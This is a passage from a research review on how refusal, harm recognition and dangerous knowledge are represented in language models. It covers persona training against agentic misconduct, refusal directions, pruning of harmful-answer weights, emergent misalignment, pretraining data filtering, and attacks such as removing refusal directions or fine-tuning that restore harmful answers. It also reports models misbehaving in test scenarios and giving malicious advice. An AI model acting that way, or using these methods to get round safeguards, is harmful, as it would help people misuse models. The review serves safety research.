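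The misconduct rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which mostly explains the company's priorities for Claude in detail. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Some of the model's restraint evidently belonged to the Claude character and did not fully extend to other AIs it played. Their explanation draws on all three views. They suggest that earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when Claude acted as an agent in situations the training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved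 AIs also helped.

The improvements from those documents and from high-quality chat examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, given how easily fine-tuning weakens refusal. But the later training also rewarded harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show that restraint taught this way would survive fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

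OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes OpenAI's public description of intended model behavior around five values, so that its models can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach these values, but gives no results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the document describes a character at all. He calls the five values "principles and rules of action" and contrasts them with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. The difference between the two companies' approaches could become useful evidence if both published comparable tests.

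### Whether "character" explains anything

If a model's malicious answers are the only evidence that it has taken on a malicious character, then using the character to explain the answers is circular. Akers found the same circularity in self-control theory.

Lu and colleagues avoid this in one experiment. They had each model play a role and answer an unrelated question, recorded its position on the Assistant Axis, and only then asked for something harmful. Models that had started further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance from the Assistant, measured separately, therefore predicts harmful answers, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The rest depends on other things, including which character the model has moved toward.

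The view can also explain unwelcome results too easily. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models that had lost their refusals did not become broadly malicious. A supporter can say that they had become an obliging character instead of a cruel one, but could have explained malice just as easily. Marks and colleagues treat some strange errors, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, as failed attempts to portray the Assistant. They may be right, but if bad behavior can be explained as another character and odd behavior as a failed portrayal, few results could refute the view.

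Some restraint also appears where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. In another test, the model had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant the user would give Claude a harmless dice problem and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

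Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also allow that post-training could add something like a content filter, which would be much closer to the barrier that the restraint view describes. There is some evidence for such a filter, since the features that exist only in post-trained models often concern refusal, although one study found that these features made up less than 1% of the total.

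### Whether refusal can change by itself

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal off and leave most of a model's knowledge and reasoning intact. That result is compatible with the learned-character view, because knowledge and reasoning aren't traits of character. A harder problem for the view is that refusal seems only weakly related to how closely a model resembles the Assistant. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis were almost unrelated in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with cosine similarities of −0.06 and −0.12. This may be why steering toward the Assistant made models more harmless without making them refuse much more.

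Zhong and Li conclude that refusal depends on persona. When they shifted the models toward a compliant persona, refusals fell sharply, and in the Llama model they almost disappeared. Removing that persona's direction restored refusals to about their normal level, while removing a random direction did not. The persona and refusal directions were only weakly related, so the compliant persona wasn't simply the opposite of refusal. However, Zhong and Li defined this persona partly through requests for information without warnings or caveats, so its lower refusal rate is not very surprising. More than half of the shifted Llama model's answers were also incoherent or otherwise unusable. The evidence would be stronger if shifting a trait with no obvious connection to compliance, such as patience or curiosity, also changed refusals.

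Refusal may not be a single trait either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions and reports that steering along different ones changes the kind of refusal a model gives. In some refusals, for example, the model cites its own nature or inability to act. Marks and colleagues would expect such differences to matter, because they argue that training a model to claim ignorance of something it knows should make the Assistant more willing to lie, while training it to say openly that it can't share the information should not.

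The models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions would be a good test of the learned-character view. Their refusals weakened even though the training data showed a polite, helpful assistant. If the models also moved away from the Assistant or became less honest and considerate, that would support the view. It would count strongly against the view if those traits stayed the same while refusals fell, and strengthening the traits did not restore refusals.

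## Whether producing harm, recognizing it and refusing it are separate inside a model

When a chatbot refuses a request for malware, it may recognize that the request is harmful and decline it while still being able to write the program. Recognition, refusal and the ability to write malware could be separate inside the model or parts of one process. The restraint view requires refusal to be separate, because it can fail on its own only if it is distinct from the behavior it restrains. The learned-content view requires harmful behavior to have its own basis, which a model could in principle lose without losing much else. On the learned-character view, refusal should depend on the model's wider sense of right and wrong.

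### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A chat model reads the user's request and then a few formatting tokens that mark where its answer should begin. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) noticed that refusal depends partly on those formatting tokens, so they compared a model's activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token.

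Requests the model handled wrongly were the most informative. When it answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last formatting token they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last formatting token seem to reflect whether the model will refuse it. Cao and colleagues later used this distinction to study fine-tuned models.

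Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, one at each position. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering a model along either one made it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

To separate recognizing harm from refusing, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm instead of asking it to carry the request out. One prompt said that a user wanted to make a cake and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed that to "No".

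Adding the refusal direction in the bomb example also produced "No", which in this test means the request is harmless. A more cautious model would be unlikely to give that answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgment, but it is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" was both the correct answer about the cake and a word that models use when they refuse.

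Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had very little effect on its internal judgment of harm. Cao and colleagues found the same after fine-tuning on harmless data. Both results fit the restraint view, but a model could recognize harm without disapproving of it. A con artist knows that fraud hurts people, and a model that has learned to approve of fraud might likewise still represent it as harmful.

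The separation also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in the late layers, and found the same general structure in five model families. It also found that a model can recognize harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognize the request as harmful.

If the gap between recognition and refusal matters, closing it should make a model safer. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two models so that harmful requests would activate the recognition and refusal directions together, and jailbreaks then succeeded almost 80% less often. Their training also included ordinary refusal examples, so linking the directions may not explain the whole drop.

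### Where the judgment of harm comes from

Models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before refusal training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studied 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a version of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. For each model, the study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to find a direction in its internal activations that separated the two. When new requests were compared in pairs, the harmful one scored higher along this direction about 98% of the time on average. Removing the refusal direction made almost no difference to this result.

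Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced a broader ability, recognizing moral content, through the training of the smaller Olmo 3 model. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the model's directions for moral content already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with those at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then shifted them by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there through the later stages. The refusal direction, by contrast, formed mostly in post-training. Its closest equivalent in the base model had a similarity of only 0.155 with the finished version. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on the test from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

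This shows that moral judgment can work without refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on moral judgment by swapping parts of the model's activity between matched requests. Swapping more of the moral representation changed the model's moral judgments more. Swapping a single direction for harm changed refusal, and widening the swap beyond that direction had little further effect on it. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation.

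This is evidence against the learned-character view for Olmo 3, whose refusals seem to depend more on signs of harm than on a wider sense of right and wrong, as if the pharmacist refused any prescription that contained certain words. But the main experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and in a less thorough test on other models, Llama's refusals responded to broad moral content. The answer may depend on how a developer trained the model.

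Probe results also need some caution, because harmful requests are easy to spot from their wording. A post titled *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that probes distinguished harmful text well even in a model close to its random starting state. Such a model has learned almost nothing, so the probes were probably detecting a few telltale words. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every request, because the harmful ones in one dataset all ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't.

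The method also affects which direction a researcher finds. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer once across all the tokens and once at the last token only. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, though each separated harmful from harmless requests well. There may be no single "harmfulness direction". The steering and swapping experiments are therefore better evidence than a probe's accuracy.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

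None of these experiments identifies what a model uses to write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. Orgad and colleagues looked for this by pruning three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. Then they scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on those answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the harmful answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer.

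Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, so the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the weight increases. The score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer roughly 10% less likely, though a real weight would usually have a far smaller effect. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The sign of the score therefore distinguishes weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them, and Orgad and colleagues pruned only the weights that promote them.

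Some of those weights also matter for ordinary tasks. The researchers scored every weight again on harmless instructions, ignoring the sign because changing an important weight can do damage in either direction. In Llama, they removed the 0.004% of weights that did most to promote harmful answers, except any that were also among the 0.07% most important for harmless instructions. Across the three models, they removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

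Removing them cut Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 in a test where the model could still refuse, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines willingness with useful detail. The score fell less, from 0.67 to 0.35, in a harder test that used new requests and disabled refusal. In that test, the pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.13 and the larger Qwen 0.46, so pruning had not removed the ability completely. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text when they could not refuse.

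Most other abilities survived. For example, Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, though its ability to follow instructions declined more. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers, but by less.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose. When they repeated the procedure with the weights most important for answering trivia questions, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method evidently doesn't find a separate set of weights for everything. However, factual recall is a demanding comparison, since a model needs facts for nearly all its work, including writing harmful instructions. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be as separable as harmful answering. A narrow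 but harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a fairer test of whether harmful answering is unusually separable.

### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

The weights were also fairly general across kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues used answers to one kind of harmful request to identify weights, pruned them, and tested the model on another kind. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights behind malware greatly reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the weights behind trivia answers.

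This fits poorly with a simple learned-content account, in which a model learns fraud from text about fraud and hate speech from hateful text, with little connection between them. It is closer to Gottfredson and Hirschi's claim that one trait underlies many offenses. But the trait they proposed was restraint, while these weights help produce the harmful answers.

The most obvious similarity between malware and hate speech is that developers train models to refuse both. The shared weights may therefore have more to do with answering the kind of request a model has learned to refuse than with harm itself. Results on harmless personal finance questions, which resemble requests for scams or insider trading, give this idea some support. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of these questions, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen still answered most of them at length, but began with an apology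 73% of the time. Orgad and colleagues had expected some such effect on harmless topics close to ones that models refuse.

### Answering, refusing and explaining

If one brain injury leaves a patient able to understand speech but not produce it, and a different injury leaves another patient able to speak fluently but not understand, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. The first patient alone would be weaker evidence, because speaking might just be harder than understanding.

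Orgad and colleagues found that producing harmful answers and refusing to give them are separate inside a model. After they pruned the weights that promote harmful answers, the models refused harmful requests even more often than before. Pruning the weights that suppress harmful answers made the models refuse less often. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6%, and it could still give detailed harmful answers. This is the strongest evidence so far for the separate restraining mechanism that the restraint view requires.

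Refusal is also more concentrated within the models than the production of harmful answers. In each of the three, pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the total, worked as well as pruning them everywhere. The researchers found no such narrow band for harmful answers. They compare refusal to a gate that a model has to pass through at one point.

Understanding harm is less clearly separate from producing it. Models pruned of the weights for harmful answers could still explain why a request was dangerous. Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. It still recognized nearly every harmful request, but it labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. To get these answers, the researchers had to bypass refusal, because the pruned models often declined even to discuss a harmful request.

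Pruning refusal did more damage to understanding. The score for Llama's explanations fell to 3.0, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen recognized only 63% of harmful requests, down from 99%. After a cruder procedure that removed about 2,600 times as many weights, the same Qwen model explained that a request to hack into a government database was harmful because of its spelling and grammar. These results are hard to reconcile with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a model's moral judgment survives the loss of refusal. Pruning may be less precise than removing a direction, or some weights may be involved in both refusing harm and understanding it.

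Orgad and colleagues also report that the weights for answering, refusing, explaining and detecting harm barely overlap. This doesn't show that the abilities are separate, because even a single ability may yield almost entirely different sets of weights. Their two procedures for removing refusal from Llama had similar effects on its behavior, yet the sets of weights they removed overlapped by only 0.02%. The changes in behavior after pruning are better evidence.

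### How preference training makes harm separable

Harmful answers are much harder to isolate in base models than in chat models. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers without lowering the model's accuracy on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points. They achieved a 92% reduction in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 48% in the base version.

The published stages of Olmo 3 show when this change happens. The researchers disabled refusal in the post-trained versions and allowed pruning to lower trivia scores by up to 10 points. Pruning could reduce harmful answers by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1% after direct preference optimization, and 95.6% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. In a Mistral chat model with no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 39.7%.

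Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds a gate that makes the model refuse, and that further training then concentrates what the model needs for harmful answers into a small set of weights. They caution that each version of Olmo also had more training than the one before, so only a controlled experiment could show whether preference training itself causes this concentration.

If the findings on Olmo are right, neither the learned-content view nor the restraint view describes the process well in its simplest form. Pretraining gave Olmo the ability to write harmful answers, but that ability wasn't clearly distinct from its other abilities. It gained the distinct basis that the learned-content view predicts only when developers trained the model against harmful answers. The restraint view correctly predicts a mechanism that blocks harmful answers, but it doesn't predict that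 training would also reorganize the ability to write them. Lee and colleagues found that preference training barely changed the weights of the models they studied. Both findings could be true, because many tiny changes might alter which weights a behavior depends on most.

### What pruned models still know

Most of a model's knowledge about harmful subjects must have survived the pruning, even if the pruned model writes nonsense in place of malware. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 examples of harmful requests and answers, and this largely restored their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples could not have taught a model enough about hacking, weapons and fraud to do this. The result also fits the prediction drawn from the Florida study of young offenders, that a small harmful dataset should mostly bring out what a model could already do.

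The recovery was incomplete. The researchers had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models that had never been pruned had a median score of 9, and the pruned ones scored lower. Some of the pruned models' answers looked like harmful help but had little useful detail. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake business reviews, an unpruned model listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one only named the tool and described it in a sentence. Pruning may have destroyed some of the detail, or 30 examples may have been too few to restore all of it.

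The experiment therefore separates knowledge from the ability to use it in a harmful answer. Pruning these weights would make the model harder to misuse, but anyone able to fine-tune it could undo much of that protection. Removing the knowledge itself would require a different approach.

### Emergent misalignment depends on other weights

If all harmful behavior depended on the same weights, pruning the weights that produce harmful answers should also prevent emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the pruned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Pruning lowered the rate of misaligned answers only in some cases, and never by much, so a model that has lost most of its ability to help with malware can still learn to give malicious answers to innocent questions.

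The researchers then looked for the weights that emergent misalignment does depend on. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and had it answer 1,000 further questions on the same subject. They used those answers to score the weights, then pruned the highest-scoring weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was malicious, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data.

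This pruning worked much better, substantially reducing emergent misalignment for every model and subject. In most cases, pruning weights found with one subject also reduced it after training on another. In one example, a user told models trained on bad medical advice that she was fed up with her husband. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, and the pruned one suggested couples therapy.

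Pruning stopped the behavior from spreading to other subjects, but the pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject of their training and scored about as high for it as the unpruned ones. The pruned weights may help produce the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found, but nobody has shown a connection.

In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues wrote that the compression of harmful abilities into a few weights "explains emergent misalignment". On that account, fine-tuning on one kind of harm engages the shared weights and so brings out all the others. The latest version drops this explanation and treats harmful compliance and emergent misalignment as distinct.

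The newer conclusion matches the distinction between compliance and malice that Betley and colleagues saw in models' behavior. Because the distinction also appears inside models, it is less likely to have come from the choice of test questions. The distinction also means the restraint view could be largely right about harmful compliance and still fail to explain unprompted malice.

### Evidence against a clean separation

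Some researchers have looked for a separate basis for safety and failed to find one. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the total change from post-training, then identified the main directions of that change. They did the same with versions they had trained only for safety. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should affect them differently from harmless fine-tuning.

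Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on either math problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay along the main directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part in random directions, this made the math training more useful and the harmful training more harmful. When they removed these directions after training on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, the models became less harmful but also worse at math. They concluded that safety is thoroughly mixed with general learning.

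The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for broad directions across whole blocks of weights, whereas Orgad and colleagues selected a tiny number of individual weights, excluding those that mattered for other tasks. A few scattered weights could be essential to harmful answers without forming a direction of their own.

Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with considerable damage to those abilities. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. It might be clearer still in larger models, which they did not test.

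Even in those models, the separation is only partial, because most harmful answers require the pruned weights but none can be produced by those weights alone. To write a convincing scam email, a model also needs grammar and knowledge of how banks write to their customers and what might worry the reader, all of which it uses in honest emails too.

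## Whether removing dangerous knowledge from training data prevents harmful behavior

The pruned models that Orgad and colleagues studied could give harmful answers again after 30 examples, because most of the knowledge behind those answers had survived. Developers can instead filter the training data so that a model never learns the material. If harmful behavior is learned content, a model that never read about a weapon should be of little use to someone building one, even if it never refuses a request. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, makes this argument about bombs. On the restraint view, such a model would still give whatever harmful help it could.

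### Models that never read the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in midtraining. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text with most of the biology relevant to biological weapons removed.

The filter first searched every document for terms that another language model had compiled from specialist papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small classifier then sorted the rest into dangerous and ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

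O'Brien and colleagues used a strict and a lighter version of the filter. Both removed everything that the word search caught in the pretraining data, which was 8.4% of it, because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to leaving dangerous text in. The strict version did the same with the midtraining data and removed 9.4% of the documents, while the lighter version also used the classifier there and removed 5.0%. Most of the midtraining documents removed were scientific papers, which rarely advocate terrorism, so in Sutherland's terms the filter mainly removed techniques rather than attitudes that favor using them.

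The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about specialist biology, a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the lightly filtered one 33.9%. Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

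Filtering hardly changed general ability. The lightly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of academic subjects, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one, and did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. To test whether the filtered models did badly in biology only because they had seen fewer exam questions, the researchers trained the lightly filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 documents in exam format. Both biology scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

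O'Brien and colleagues never trained these models to refuse anything, so refusals can't explain the low scores. The models knew less, and the missing knowledge had come from a fairly small part of the training data.

### How long the ignorance lasts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier studies, several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid such safeguards.

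The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activity. At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. We would expect this from Jain and colleagues' idea of a wrapper, since a filtered model has much less hidden ability to uncover.

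The resistance is less impressive in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be the harder part. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

They also tried mixing false biology into the midtraining data, expecting a misinformed model to be safer than an ignorant one. The misinformed models generally weren't safer, and the false documents often raised their scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, some of what looks like biology knowledge on the test is only familiarity with how biologists write.

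Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a newer method that alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately make the model worse at medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. How quickly a model relearns a subject evidently depends on more than whether it has read about it. The method also removes some knowledge that developers want to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

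### Ignorance is not unwillingness

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 difficult questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt. Every defense failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

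The filtered model hasn't learned the dangerous information, but if it is given that information, it will repeat it to anyone who asks. This is close to what we would expect if harmful behavior is a failure of restraint. The experiment clearly separates ignorance from unwillingness because the models had no safety training that could have made them unwilling.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use it when a document supplies it, which matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the model's help, so the model may add little danger. It could still add danger if the person needs the model to explain the document. A company that runs its own model could also use this ability to keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for users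 the company trusts.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works against every kind of harmful behavior. Maini and colleagues and a separate team filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to attempt harmful requests. Being rude or obliging requires no particular knowledge, and a model can learn either from almost any kind of text. But precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so filtering out those documents can prevent a model from learning them.

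To test this distinction, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, only one of which had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned both models on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and in a separate attack they put such examples in the prompt. They graded answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to help and how useful the help was. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt.

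This evidence supports the distinction only weakly, because it comes from one pair of small models and O'Brien and colleagues formed their hypothesis partly to explain results they had already seen. A later review by many of the same researchers, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), agrees that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and not for simple propensities, but it also cites a study in which filtering failed for narrower scientific topics. Those topics involve precise knowledge too, so precision alone doesn't determine whether a filter will work.

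Deep Ignorance is good evidence for the learned-content view's claim about knowledge, at least in biology. It provides little evidence on the view's claim about characters, because the researchers removed science papers and tested the models with exam questions that could not have revealed whether a model was malicious.

### What filters miss

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test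 whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues had trouble finding a good filter. Of the six classifiers they compared, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents, but running it on all the training data would have cost too much. They then used a small fine-tuned model to scan the data and Claude to check what it flagged. This combination slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge, so they went back to the small model alone. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the test documents, which other models had written.

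Filters remove some harmless text and miss some dangerous text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one of the Deep Ignorance classifiers caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Making a filter stricter lets less dangerous text through but removes more harmless text.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by training on the dangerous text but controlling where the model stores what it learns. They reserved a small share of the weights. On text that a classifier has confidently labeled dangerous, training changes only those weights. On text labeled safe, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

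In one experiment, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove the Spanish. Ordinary filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories escaped it. Reserving weights for Spanish lost effectiveness more gradually, because stories that the labels had missed still mostly changed the weights that already handled Spanish. Removing those weights therefore tended to remove what the model had learned from the unlabeled stories too.

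They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with a normal model, compared with 13 million after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Strict filtering also required 92 million tokens and lighter filtering 85 million, so the method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates bad labels. The method slowed training on other subjects by about 6%.

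Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method, in which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic gave a model separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions. A hospital laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public uses one without it. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

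These methods have to start when pretraining does, so they can't be used on a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. The method trains only designated networks on hazardous text. It trains the other networks on general text with the designated ones switched off, which is supposed to make the hazardous knowledge in those other networks fade. Developers could then remove the designated networks.

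### Skills that a model can rebuild

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the later training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Later training without the cyberattack material therefore still produced about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points).

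Moonshot did not set out to teach the model hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traces the skill to security text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as not wanting to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model, which is a more modest aim than making the model ignorant of hacking.

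The most likely reason that so much hacking skill survived is that it overlaps with ordinary programming. A programmer who can trace why a program crashes already understands much of what an attacker needs to know about its weaknesses. Much of the knowledge in the biology tests is harder to deduce from related knowledge, because it consists of findings that somebody had to make in a laboratory. Reinforcement learning widens this difference, because a model rewarded for writing programs that work can discover techniques that no document in its training data describes.

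The Kimi result isn't a clean test of this explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Some of the 81% may reflect old knowledge that coding practice made usable. A proper test would need a model trained without text about hacking at any stage.

K3 was much better at other tasks than at exploiting software, which suggests that general ability isn't always enough to make a model good at hacking. The Decoder offers one possible reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that is right, Moonshot accidentally filtered K3's training data, and the filtering worked until Moonshot added much more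 training. Both the accusation and the explanation are unproven.

Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. They cite research in which models pieced together general knowledge from hints scattered across their training data. They also single out hacking as hard to filter because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic similarly notes that removable modules can't help if a dangerous skill is too mixed up with general knowledge to separate.

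### Filtering in the largest models

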